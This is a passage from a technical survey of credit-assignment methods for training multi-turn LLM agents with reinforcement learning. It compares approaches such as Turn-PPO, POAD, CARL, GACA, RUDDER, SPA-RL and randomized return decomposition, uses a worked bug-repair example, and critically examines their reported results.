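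| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3 1.7B, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3 1.7B, with reasoning | Collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 3B | Collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 7B | Collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Token-level PPO also stayed stable in the settings where GRPO collapsed, so the critic, rather than the larger unit, prevented the collapse. Moving from tokens to turns raised the average reward by only 0.01 to 0.03 on WebShop, but by 19 and 29 per cent on Sokoban. Li and colleagues changed the critic, the ratio and the discount settings together, so it is hard to say which produced the gain.

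### POAD

A single score for a response doesn't identify the words that mattered. If an agent can choose among three commands that differ only in their last word, and "walk to kitchen" is the right one, "kitchen" deserves the credit. *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (Wen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces POAD, a method that divides an action's credit among its words in this way.

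POAD's critic estimates the value after every token, and each token's credit is the change in that estimate. In turn 2 of the bug repair, the value might stay at 0.40 while the agent writes its reasoning, then fall to 0.30 at the token that names the wrong file. That token would get −0.10 and the others zero, so the token credits still add up to the turn's credit.

Wen and colleagues found a flaw in the obvious way of doing this, which applies the same discount after every token. With a discount of 0.95, the first token of a ten-token command receives 63 per cent of the reward that follows the command. The first token of a 128-token program receives about 0.15 per cent. Later tokens therefore look more important simply because they come later. POAD applies no discount within an action and the usual discount between actions:

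- Within an action, the target for the value after token j is the value after token j + 1.
- At the end of the action, the target is the reward plus γ times the value at the start of the next turn.

Experiments with POAD used 7-billion-parameter models on a cooking game, simulated household tasks and data-science programming. On the game and household tasks, where commands are 5 to 10 tokens long, POAD learned faster than a method that scores whole actions, and its final performance was at least as good. It also beat the version with a discount after every token, by a wider margin on the programming tasks, where actions can be up to 128 tokens long. Removing the discount altogether made results worse on a household task.

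Turn-PPO and POAD disagree about whether a critic should work token by token, and neither study compares the two. They agree that any discount should apply only between turns. POAD's longest actions are much shorter than a software agent's turns.

### CARL

A third approach keeps the turn as the unit but gives some turns no credit. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer questions by searching and reading web pages. At 294 points in 70 attempts, they had the agent choose its next action again several times, each time finishing the task without further randomness. The choice made almost no difference to the result at over half of the points, but the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4 at about a tenth of them.

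Measuring every point like this takes a lot of compute, so CARL instead uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's next output is. It estimates entropy from how improbable the model's own sampled responses are, averaged per token. CARL starts extra attempts from the points with the highest entropy and credits each action with the resulting change in average reward. It trains only on actions for which it has sampled an alternative from the same point.

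With a 4-billion-parameter model and up to 32 actions per attempt, CARL used 32.0 actions per question in its updates, 72 per cent fewer than GRPO's 115.2. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was slightly higher, at 59.2 against 57.4.

CARL's saving is smaller than it sounds, because both methods took the same number of optimisation steps and CARL had the agent generate more actions per question (141.3 against 115.2). Shen and colleagues measured computing time in a setting with at most ten actions, where CARL took 404 GPU hours and GRPO took 423. A lighter version of CARL took 253 hours and scored about the same as GRPO.

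CARL's accuracy depends much more on assigning better credit to the chosen turns than on skipping the others. The F1 score fell from 58.4 to 57.5 when Shen and colleagues trained on all actions, and to 52.9 when they kept the selection but gave each action the final outcome as its reward.

### GACA

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) keeps every turn but varies how finely it assigns credit. Its method, GACA, combines the usual advantage for the whole transcript with an advantage for each step, calculated by comparing that step with others that began from the same observation.

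The mix depends on how unlikely the agent's response was. GACA takes the average negative log-probability per token of each response and divides it by the average over the transcript. A result c of 1 means the response was as surprising as usual, and 2 means twice as surprising. The weight on the step-level advantage is then:

w = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

A = (1 − w) × (transcript advantage) + w × (step advantage)

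Turn 2 of the bug repair has a transcript advantage of +0.60 and would have a step advantage of −0.10 if the step comparison were perfect. At c = 1, the step advantage has a weight of 0.75 and the mixture is +0.075, so training still slightly encourages the wrong path. The mixture turns negative only when c exceeds about 1.43.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models on WebShop and ALFWorld, and the success rates below are percentages. GACA takes its step comparison from GiGPO, and HGPO refines that comparison by also using earlier steps.

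| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, original results | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HGPO, best results | 94.85 | 95.96 | 78.12 | 79.29 |
| GACA | 96.88 | 98.18 | 80.99 | 83.59 |

This table makes GACA look somewhat better than it should. The other rows come from earlier papers with different training lengths. GACA's smaller ALFWorld model trained for 300 updates, compared with 160 for HGPO, and scored 92.19 per cent after 150 updates. Each GACA result comes from one training run, and the ALFWorld figures are for the checkpoint that scored best in validation.

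The study's internal comparisons are more informative about the choice of unit. On ALFWorld with the smaller model, transcript credit alone reached 85.94 per cent, step credit alone reached 84.60, and an equal mixture of the two reached 93.05. The errors in transcript and step credit therefore seem to differ, and averaging the two kinds of credit helps.

The case for varying the mixture is weaker. GACA's 96.88 per cent is 3.83 points above the equal mixture, or about five of the 128 test tasks. Shuffling the surprise scores among the steps of each transcript lowered success to 88.54 per cent, which suggests it matters which steps get the finer credit. But a constant weight with nearly the same average reached 92.41 per cent. Either random weights lower success or results vary by several points between training runs, and without repeated runs one can't tell which.

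### Entropy and importance

CARL and GACA both use the model's uncertainty to find the steps that deserve finer credit. But uncertainty is not the same as importance, which *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relates to how much the values of the available actions differ. A model can be very uncertain even when its choice doesn't matter. In turn 6 of the bug repair, for example, the agent could word its report in hundreds of ways without affecting the outcome.

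The opposite case, where the model is confidently wrong, is worse for training. If an agent nearly always opens the wrong file first, its entropy there is low, so CARL is unlikely to try alternatives even though another choice would help. Shen and colleagues expect CARL to do worse than GRPO in such cases and recommend teaching weak models from examples first.

The way a policy was trained can even reverse the relation between entropy and importance. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) describes robots trained to act as randomly as possible while still earning reward. They learn to act randomly where the choice matters little and purposefully where it matters a lot, so their entropy is high in unimportant situations.

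The evidence from language models is mixed. Shen and colleagues found higher entropy at the points where the choice of action mattered. The GACA study compared 32 pairs of steps, each pair from one transcript, and found that the agent's actions varied more at the more surprising step. The values of those actions did not clearly vary more. Their estimated variation was 0.17 at the more surprising steps and 0.25 at the others, with an uncertainty range that allowed a difference in either direction. If GACA's varying weights help, the reason may not be that they reflect how important each step is.

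### Units for 10, 100 and 1,000 turns

For transcripts of about 10 turns, a sensible default is to assign reward to each turn, combined with some credit for the whole transcript. Most of the experiments above used transcripts near this length. WebShop allows 10 to 15 actions, and the search agents averaged about five.

For transcripts of about 100 turns, the choice is largely a matter of judgement, since even ALFWorld episodes stop at 50. Groups of five to ten turns seem reasonable, each ending where possible at something checkable, such as a test run. A new group should also start when the agent changes direction, so that a mistake and its correction are in separate groups. Scoring single turns is worthwhile mainly within groups that gained or lost a lot.

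None of these studies covers 1,000 turns, so advice for that length is a guess based on arithmetic. In the bug repair, reducing the standard error at one point to 0.05 took about 84 reruns. At that rate, scoring 1,000 turns would take 84,000 partial reruns, while scoring 20 phases would take 1,680. It makes sense to score the phases first and divide only those with large gains or losses, although this would miss a phase in which a serious mistake and a good recovery cancelled each other out.

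## Fitting per-step rewards that add up to the final outcome

Return decomposition trains a model to produce per-step rewards that add up to the outcome reward. It uses only finished transcripts already in the logs, each with one outcome reward, so it doesn't require rerunning the agent or having people label the steps.

### RUDDER

RUDDER, short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards", uses an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues train it on finished attempts to predict the final reward. After each step they record its prediction given everything up to that point, and the reward for a step is the change in the prediction:

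rₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁

If the last prediction differs from the true reward, the method adds the difference as a correction after the final step. The table applies the method to the bug repair with two invented models, one that predicts the true success probabilities and one that is less accurate.

| Turn | Accurate model's prediction | Reward | Rougher model's prediction | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
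| 1 | 0.40 | +0.40 | 0.45 | +0.45 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.55 | +0.25 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| 4 | 0.90 | +0.35 | 0.80 | +0.25 |
| 5 | 1.00 | +0.10 | 0.95 | +0.15 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Correction | | 0 | | +0.05 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 1.00 |

The predictions start from zero, so turn 1 receives the starting value of 0.40 on top of its true credit of 0. That 0.40 depends only on the task, and subtracting a baseline removes it.

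The correction can be much larger than 0.05. If the agent's own tests pass but the grader's hidden tests fail, the outcome is 0, and a model that ended at 0.95 needs a correction of −0.95. The total is then right, but almost the whole penalty comes after the last turn and doesn't show which turn caused the failure.

With the correction included, every attempt earns the same total as before. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two reward schemes return-equivalent if every policy earns the same average total under both, and they prove that return-equivalent schemes have the same best policies. This guarantee is limited because it would hold even if the first five turns received random amounts and the sixth made up the difference. It also doesn't ensure that training will find the best policy, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe as difficult to prove.

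Dividing the outcome well among the steps makes learning faster. In their analysis, the ideal division makes the rewards still to come add up to zero on average at every point. The accurate model does this. After turn 2 it predicts a 0.30 chance of success, so the later rewards will add up to +0.70 if the agent succeeds and −0.30 if it fails, and 0.30 × 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.30 = 0. A learner can therefore judge turn 2 by its own reward of −0.10 and ignore the later rewards as noise. If it instead adds up all the rewards from turn 2 onwards, as plain REINFORCE does, it gets −0.10 + 0.70 = +0.60 in a successful run, which is the same value GRPO gave the wrong path.

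A learner that uses only immediate rewards never uses the correction, so it depends on accurate predictions. In the Atari experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues combined advantages computed from the new and original rewards, giving the new rewards more weight when the final prediction was more accurate. With rewards scaled to between −10 and 10, a prediction error of 2 or more reduced that weight to zero.

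### Getting the model to predict early

The method described so far does not ensure that the prediction changes at the step that led to the reward. Suppose a game agent needs a key to open a door, and the screen shows a key symbol once the agent picks up the key. The network can then predict the reward from the last screen alone, without changing its prediction when the agent picks up the key, so that step earns no reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away, because a later state accounts for the reward in place of the action that caused it.

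To counter this, they give the network the difference between consecutive states, which contains the key symbol only at the step where the agent picks up the key. The network has to store the event at that step, so its prediction can change there too. This would work less well on agent transcripts because agents repeat themselves. A closing report may be entirely new text and still restate everything that mattered.

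They also change what the network learns to predict. Its training loss is:

L = L_end + 0.1 × (L_every + L_ahead + L_side)

- L_end is the squared error of the last prediction.
- L_every is the average squared error of the predictions at all steps.
- L_ahead is the error in forecasting what the network's own prediction will be ten steps later.
- L_side is the average error on three side tasks, namely estimating the action value and the original rewards over the next 10 and 50 frames.

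L_every would probably matter most for an agent transcript, where the original rewards are zero until the end. After turn 3 of the bug repair, the agent goes on to succeed 55 per cent of the time. Predicting 0 there gives an average squared error of 0.55, while predicting 0.55 gives about 0.25. The best prediction at each step is therefore the probability of success from that step, and predicting 0 until the end increases the loss.

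A model that predicts the success probability after every turn does the same job as a critic. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say they began the RUDDER project with an LSTM as a value function, which failed because returns vary too much at the start of a sequence. RUDDER's network instead learns to predict first at the end, where there is less uncertainty. Its errors there train it to store decisive early events, even while its early predictions are still poor. Subtracting consecutive predictions also cancels the errors they share.

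That explanation is plausible for an LSTM, which has to store an event when it happens or lose it. It applies less to a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, which can access turn 3 directly when it processes turn 6.

On small tasks, RUDDER learned much faster than the alternatives. In the grid where only the first two moves affect the reward, it needed about 1,200 attempts when the reward was delayed by 25 steps. Reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to the original one, needed about 112,000 attempts with the best method at that delay. SARSA(λ), a standard method that passes rewards back through recent steps, needed about 454,000.

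The Atari results were mixed. RUDDER's final score was higher than PPO's in 29 of the 52 games and lower in 23. In Bowling, where the reward comes long after the throw, RUDDER raised the final score from 56 to 192. In Hero, the score fell from 32,383 to 15,068. Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute this drop to spurious rewards and a poor result in Double Dunk to explaining away, so the remedies don't always work, even in games.

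### Least-squares decomposition

A simpler method, which Ren and colleagues credit to a 2021 paper by Efroni and colleagues, has the model output a reward for each step directly. The only requirement is that the rewards add up to the outcome:

L(θ) = E[(R − Σₜ r_θ(sₜ, aₜ))²]

Here r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward that a model with parameters θ gives to step t, and the average is over the collected transcripts. The sum of the rewards up to step t corresponds to RUDDER's prediction gₜ, but this loss penalizes its error only at the final step. So least-squares decomposition amounts to using L_end without the terms that encourage early prediction.

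For the bug repair, the loss imposes one condition on six numbers. Each of these divisions meets it exactly:

| Division | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the last turn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Mostly on the repair | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Accurate RUDDER model | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0 |

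One can choose any five of the numbers freely and set the sixth to whatever brings the total to 1. The problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data don't determine a single answer. Even the third row, which looks sensible, rewards the agent for opening the wrong file.

More transcripts help when they contain the same steps in different combinations. A 31 × 31 grid with four moves has 3,844 combinations of cell and move, and thousands of attempts by different routes can determine many of their rewards. But a language-model agent's situations don't repeat, so another 64-turn transcript adds 64 new unknowns and only one condition, that their sum match the outcome. The method is usable only because a single model produces all the rewards and tends to give similar rewards to similar turns.

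Even unlimited data would not remove all the ambiguity in the per-step rewards. If every attempt begins by reading the issue and ends by writing a report, adding 0.2 to the reward for reading and subtracting 0.2 from the reward for reporting leaves every total unchanged.

### Why the last turn tends to take the reward

Among all the divisions that fit, a flexible model is likely to find something close to the first row of the table. The reason lies in how the loss changes with the reward for a single step:

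∂L/∂rₜ = −2 × (R − Σ r)

The right-hand side is the same for every t, so each transcript pushes all its step rewards up equally if their total is too low, or down equally if it is too high. The model can learn to give steps different rewards only from differences between transcripts.

Suppose the reward model has so far learned only that the average outcome is 0.40. A successful attempt pushes its step rewards up in proportion to 0.60, and a failed one pushes them down in proportion to 0.40. Over many attempts, the push on the wrong path averages −0.10, as it did with GRPO. If the tests pass only in successful attempts, the push on a step that shows a passing test is +0.60 every time.

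The model therefore learns to recognise passing tests much faster than it learns that the wrong path is harmful. Once it can read the result at the end of each transcript, its predicted totals are right and the error is close to zero. The gradient for every other step is then also close to zero, so the model learns little more about turn 2.

The result is usually clear from the end of a transcript. In the bug repair, the history contains the test output by turn 6, and the report repeats it. In other tasks, the agent may say that it has finished, or reach the turn limit before finishing.

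Rewarding early turns also makes the fitting harder. If the model gives turn 3 a reward of 0.25 and the attempt later fails, it has to give some later turn a negative reward to cancel the 0.25. A model that gives no reward until the end doesn't have to learn these offsets.

If the model assigns all of the reward to the last turn, it has reproduced the outcome reward, and training it was wasted effort. The result is worse for a learner that uses only immediate rewards, because that learner would train the agent only on writing the closing report.

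The reward tends to collapse onto the last turn, and how much it does depends on the model and how long it trains. All steps receive some push at the start of training, and a model that stops training early may keep part of the reward spread out. Ren and colleagues add a variance penalty, which discourages unequal rewards within a transcript.

### SPA-RL

*SPA-RL* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) applied least-squares decomposition to language-model agents. Its progress estimator is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a small extra network on top. For each turn, this network takes the model's internal representation of the history and the agent's response, and returns one number, the turn's contribution. The estimator scores a response before its tool result comes back, so in the bug repair it could use the passing test only from turn 6 onwards.

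The agent, also a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, first learned by imitating expert transcripts. It then attempted each training task ten times, and the estimator trained for one pass over these attempts with the squared loss given above. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in text, the 2,851 training tasks produced about 28,500 outcomes. At the benchmark's average of eight turns, the estimator had to divide these outcomes among roughly 230,000 turns.

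For reinforcement learning with PPO, Wang and colleagues added a bonus for actions that the environment can execute:

reward for a turn = contribution + 0.5 × (1 if the action is executable, otherwise 0)

The results below are for 134 ALFWorld tasks in the benchmark's unseen test set. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Training | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 73.1% | 98 |
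| PPO with the outcome reward | 73.9% | 99 |
| SPA-RL, contributions only | 77.6% | 104 |
| SPA-RL, executability bonus only | 77.6% | 104 |
| SPA-RL, both | 79.1% | 106 |

Using contributions with the executability bonus solved two more tasks than using the bonus alone. With 134 tasks, a success rate near 78 per cent has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so that gain could easily be chance, as could the five-task difference between contributions alone and ordinary PPO. The PPO baseline is also weak, since outcome training helped the imitation-trained agent solve only one more task. Pu and colleagues, who used much more data per task, got far larger gains from outcome training.

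The margins on the other two benchmarks were similar. SPA-RL reached 64.1 per cent on WebShop, 1.1 points ahead of the next-best method, and 53.4 per cent on VirtualHome, another set of household tasks, where it was 1.3 points ahead. These leads amount to about two tasks out of 200 on WebShop and three out of 247 on VirtualHome.

A more useful experiment replaced the estimator's rewards with other numbers. Random rewards and equal shares did no better than ordinary PPO, and estimates from reruns of the agent did better but fell short of SPA-RL. This suggests that the estimator learned something about which turns matter. If the estimator had put all the reward on the last turn, its contributions would have been nearly the same as the outcome reward, and the gain from 99 to 104 tasks would be hard to explain except as noise. Wang and colleagues don't report the last turn's share of the reward,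 which would have tested this directly.

The reported advantage over PPO also grew with the length of the task, reaching 25 per cent on tasks of 25 to 29 steps. The 134 test tasks were spread over several length groups, so a 25 per cent gain could mean five completed tasks instead of four.

Wang and colleagues prove that dividing the outcome reward across turns leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. The proof holds whether the division is good or bad, so it doesn't show that the credit is right. It also omits the executability bonus, which can be larger than the rest of the reward. Without discounting, an agent that succeeds in eight executable turns earns 5 (1 for success and 4 in bonuses), while one that fails after 20 executable turns earns 10. Success rates still rose, but longer training with this reward could teach an agent to waste time.

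Their argument against ordinary PPO is also too strong. They assume the expected outcome is the same at every point in an attempt, which would make a critic's residuals zero everywhere except at the end. In the bug repair, the expected outcome changes at four of the six turns, so an accurate critic would have a nonzero residual at each of those turns. Critics may fail to learn these changes in practice, but that isn't a flaw in PPO's formula.

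Wang and colleagues say the estimator needs tuning for each domain. They haven't tested it on attempts lasting thousands of steps; the highest average length in their tests was 11.5 turns, on VirtualHome.

### Larger and smaller shares

Fitting rewards to larger units reduces the number of unknowns. In *HISR*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that one sub-goal often spans several turns, so they use GPT-4o to divide each transcript by sub-goal and apply the same squared loss to the segments. The bug repair might be divided into understanding the issue, finding the file and fixing it. The outcome still constrains only the sum of the three rewards, so two of them remain free.

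Lu and colleagues next multiply each segment's reward by an estimate of its importance, then rescale the results so that their squares add up to 1 within each transcript. The resulting rewards no longer add up to the outcome. Suppose a failed attempt has segment rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02, all of equal importance. Rescaling turns them into 0.67, 0.33 and 0.67, so training could encourage every segment of the failed attempt.

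*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides a reward model's score for a single response among its tokens. It scores the partial response after every token and gives that token the change in score. This is RUDDER's subtraction with an existing reward model as the predictor, so it needs no extra training. The shares add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. Subtracting the prompt's score doesn't change which response is best, because it is the same for all responses to that prompt.

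In question-answering experiments with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, RED outperformed both PPO and a second training method on the reward model's scores and GPT-4's judgements. A rival method that split the score according to the reward model's attention weights did worse than plain PPO. Developers train reward models to compare complete responses, which does not ensure that the predictor's scores for unfinished ones are meaningful, and those scores may change only near the end. This weakness would matter more for agents than for the single responses Li and colleagues tested.

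Some token-level methods don't learn the division from the outcome at all. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) starts from a relevance score for each token and each reward, and multiplies the advantage by a weight:

weight = (1 − β) + β × (token's relevance ÷ average relevance)

With β at 0.5, a token with twice the average relevance gets a weight of 1.5, and an irrelevant one gets 0.5. The weights average 1, so the response keeps its total credit. As with return-equivalence, preserving the total doesn't ensure that the credit is divided correctly, which here depends on the accuracy of the relevance scores.

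### Two steps that are both necessary

Adding up to the outcome is a harder requirement when steps depend on each other. Take again the bug that needs two correct edits in different files, where no fixed reward per edit fits the outcomes exactly. The fitted rewards also change with the agent's skill. If each edit is right with probability p, independently of the other, the best fit is:

predicted outcome = −p² + p × (number of correct edits)

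| Chance that each edit is right | Reward for a correct edit | Chance that both are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The same correct edit earns 0.1 when a weak agent makes it and 0.9 when a strong one does, because its usefulness depends on whether the other edit is right too. An estimator trained only on early attempts will therefore undervalue both edits once the agent improves. SPA-RL could have this problem because it trains its estimator once, before reinforcement learning begins.

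Although fixed rewards fit poorly, they have the advantage of giving credit for a correct edit even when the attempt fails. When p is 0.1, 18 per cent of attempts contain exactly one correct edit, but only the 1 per cent with both edits correct earn an outcome reward.

Fixed rewards do much worse when two steps interfere. Suppose either of two edits would fix a bug, but making both breaks the program. If the agent makes each edit independently half the time, half of the attempts with the first edit succeed, and so do half of those without it. The same is true of the second edit. The best fixed reward for each edit is therefore zero, even though the two edits together completely determine whether the tests pass.

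An estimator that receives the history can represent both cases, but many ways of dividing the outcome among the steps then fit the squared loss equally well. RUDDER removes this ambiguity by requiring a prediction at every step. For the bug that needs both edits, with p at 0.5, the success probability starts at 0.25, rises to 0.50 after a correct first edit and reaches 1 after a correct second one, so the edits receive rewards of +0.25 and +0.50.

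If the agent makes the same two edits in the opposite order, their rewards swap. This is reasonable for training, since a correct edit raises the chance of success more when the other is already in place. But the rewards don't mean that one edit contributed twice as much to the repair as the other. The Shapley value, which averages each edit's reward over both orders, is 0.375 for each.

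## Regularising per-step predictions so that the last step does not take all the reward

Many ways of dividing the outcome among the steps give an equally low squared loss, and a flexible model tends to learn the one that assigns everything to the last step. A regulariser is an extra term in the training loss that raises the loss for some of these divisions more than for others. One family of methods favours rewards that are similar across a transcript. Another trains the model to predict the outcome after every step and ties each prediction to the later ones. The two families behave quite differently when a single step decided the outcome.

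### Uniform redistribution

The crudest way to stop the last step from taking everything is to give every step an equal share. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, built a training method on this idea. It rewards an action in a given situation with the average return of all past attempts that contain it:

r(s, a) = average of R over the attempts that contain (s, a)

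Within one attempt, every step receives the same credit. Steps still end up with different rewards, because they occur in different attempts. In one of the study's examples, an agent chooses A or B and then C or D. The sequence A, D returns 3 and the other three sequences return 1. If the agent tries each sequence once, the rewards are:

| Action | Returns of the attempts that contain it | Reward |
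|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 2 |
| B | 1, 1 | 1 |
| C | 1, 1 | 1 |
| D | 3, 1 | 2 |

A and D each get a higher reward than B and C, although nobody worked out which of the two mattered. If the agent then chooses the sequence A, D in seven attempts out of ten and each other sequence once, the reward for A and D rises to 2.75 each, while B and C stay at 1.

Gangwani and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that received their whole reward at the end of an attempt. TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, scored 235 on Hopper (a one-legged robot) with the delayed reward and 2,981 with the redistributed one. On HalfCheetah, its score rose from −123 to 6,844. Each score is an average over five runs, and the differences are far larger than the spread between runs.

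The version for robots labels each step with the return of its own attempt and relies on the value network to average over similar steps. GRPO already labels each turn of a language-model agent with its attempt's return, so uniform redistribution adds nothing to GRPO unless a learned model averages over similar turns.

Equal shares are a sensible fallback. *MemCalib* (2026), which trains agents to use their memory well, shifts credit between the tokens of a response while keeping the response's average advantage fixed. Without evidence about individual tokens, it reverts to GRPO's uniform assignment.

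### Randomized return decomposition

Ren and colleagues found a way to mix equal shares with the least-squares fit. Their method, randomized return decomposition, picks K of a transcript's T steps at random, adds up the rewards of those steps and scales the sum by T/K. The reward model has to predict the outcome from that sample alone:

L_K = E[(R − (T/K) × sum of the K sampled rewards)²]

In the bug repair, suppose K = 1 and the model puts the whole reward on turn 6. Five times out of six, the sample misses turn 6, so the model predicts 0 and the squared error is 1. When the sample includes turn 6, the model predicts 6 × 1 = 6 and the squared error is 25. The average squared error is (5 × 1 + 25)/6 = 5. A model that gives each turn 1/6 always predicts 1 and has no error.

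The theorem behind the method says exactly how much an uneven division costs. For one transcript, write S for the sum of all T rewards and Ŝ for the scaled sum from the sample. Expanding the square around S gives:

E[(R − Ŝ)²] = (R − S)² + 2(R − S) × E[S − Ŝ] + E[(S − Ŝ)²]

Every step is equally likely to enter the sample, so Ŝ equals S on average and the middle term is zero. The last term is the variance of Ŝ. Since Ŝ is T times the mean of K rewards drawn without replacement, the standard formula for such a mean applies. With v for the variance of the rewards within the transcript, it gives:

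Var(Ŝ) = T² × (v/K) × (T − K)/(T − 1)

The fraction (T − K)/(T − 1) is the same as 1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1). Averaged over transcripts, the loss is therefore:

L_K = ordinary decomposition loss + E[T² × v × (1/K)(1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))]

The added term is the variance penalty. It is largest at K = 1 and vanishes at K = T, where the sample is the whole transcript. For T = 6 the factor after v is 1 at K = 1, 0.4 at K = 2 and 0.2 at K = 3. The four divisions below all add up to the outcome exactly, so the penalty is their entire loss:

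| Division of the bug repair | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the last turn | 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Accurate RUDDER model | 1.19 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Mostly on the repair | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Equal shares | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty is by far the largest for the collapsed division. But it is also lower for the division that gives the agent +0.05 for opening the wrong file than for the accurate one, which gives −0.10. The penalty measures only how uneven the rewards are and contains no information about which turn helped.

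Equal shares incur no penalty, but the model still learns unequal ones because it has to compute each reward from its input. If that input is a single step, the same step must get the same reward in successful and failed attempts, so the model can't assign 1/6 per step in the former and 0 in the latter. It can predict the outcome only by giving different steps different rewards.

### Results on robots and Atari games

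The main experiments used simulated robots, with K = 64. Ren and colleagues compared the method with ordinary least-squares decomposition, which they obtained by subtracting an estimate of the variance penalty from the loss. In most tasks the penalised version learned faster and reached a better final policy. It also generally beat uniform redistribution and RUDDER.

They then varied K from 1 to 128. Larger values generally did better, though the gains at the top of the range were small except on HalfCheetah, where attempts always run to full length. So some penalty helped, but a strong one hurt. Every training batch held 256 steps, so it contained 256 samples at K = 1 but only two at K = 128. The experiment therefore varied the number of attempts per batch along with the penalty.

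The comparison with the version without the penalty is also confounded. That version still predicts from 64 random steps, so it keeps the sampling noise without the term that discourages it. Some of its disadvantage may come from noisier gradients. A fairer test would compute the sum over all steps and add the penalty separately.

That test would be possible with language-model agents. A transformer that reads a transcript once can output a reward at the end of every turn, so the exact sum takes almost no extra computation. Random sampling saves computation mainly when the model has to process each step separately. With an exact sum, the penalty can have a weight that doesn't depend on K.

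Running robots are also a favourable case. They cover a similar distance at each step, and the learned rewards closely followed that distance. A preference for equal rewards does little damage when the true rewards are nearly equal. Rewards are more irregular in Atari games. Across four of them, with five runs each, the method came first in three and lost to uniform redistribution in the fourth.

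### When each step's input is the whole history

For a language-model agent, the natural input to the reward model is the transcript so far, and this changes what the penalty does. With K = 1 and attempts of equal length, Ren and colleagues show that the best reward for a step is the average outcome of the attempts that contain it, divided by T. If the step's input is the whole history, including the latest tool result, that average is the probability of success from there:

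r(turn t) = V(after turn t) / T

For the bug repair, the rewards are:

| Turn | Success probability after | Reward at K = 1 | True credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the issue | 0.40 | 0.067 | 0 |
| 2. Wrong path | 0.30 | 0.050 | −0.10 |
| 3. Opens the right file | 0.55 | 0.092 | +0.25 |
| 4. Writes the fix | 0.90 | 0.150 | +0.35 |
| 5. Runs the tests | 1.00 | 0.167 | +0.10 |
| 6. Reports | 1.00 | 0.167 | 0 |

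The wrong path receives a reward of 0.30/6 = +0.05, and the report receives more than the fix. Like raw success probabilities, these rewards depend on position rather than improvement. An agent trained to maximise them would have a reason to keep adding turns after the tests had passed.

The per-step rewards still contain the information needed for proper credit. Multiplying each reward by six and then subtracting the previous turn's scaled reward, as RUDDER does with its predictions, gives −0.10 for turn 2. But then the model is simply a critic with its output divided by T, and fitting rewards that sum to the return no longer plays a role.

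Unequal lengths distort the rewards further. Ren and colleagues derive the general formula as the sum of T × R over the attempts containing the turn, divided by the sum of T² over the same attempts. Suppose a turn occurs in one successful attempt of six turns and one failed attempt of twelve. Averaging R/T would give 0.083, but the formula gives 6/(36 + 144) = 0.033. Long attempts weigh more because scaling by T magnifies their errors. If failing agents tend to continue until the turn limit, they will lower the reward of every turn they share with shorter successes.

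Memorisation is a bigger danger. A large model that trains repeatedly on a few thousand transcripts may learn to recognise each one from its first turn. It can then predict the outcome from the start and give every turn R/T. This brings both the fitting error and the penalty to zero for any K below T, so no other division of the reward can do better. The penalty then leads to equal shares instead of a sensible spread, and all six turns of the bug repair get the same credit again.

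Training for a single pass over the transcripts, as SPA-RL did, makes this less likely, and so does hiding most of the history from the reward model. But hiding the history also reduces accuracy, because "opens this file" alone doesn't show whether it is the right file for the issue.

### Temporally coherent reward modelling

The other family of methods regularises predictions of the outcome instead of the rewards. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, developed such a method at Meta for reward models trained on human preferences. These models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The usual training loss looks only at the score after the last token:

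L_pair = −log σ(r_end(preferred) − r_end(rejected))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. The scores at earlier tokens are therefore mostly noise. Temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM) adds two terms for each response, where r_k is the score after token k:

L_ahead = Σ (r_k − stop[r_end])²

L_smooth = Σ (r_k − stop[r_{k+1}])²

L = L_pair + 0.01 × L_ahead + 0.1 × L_smooth

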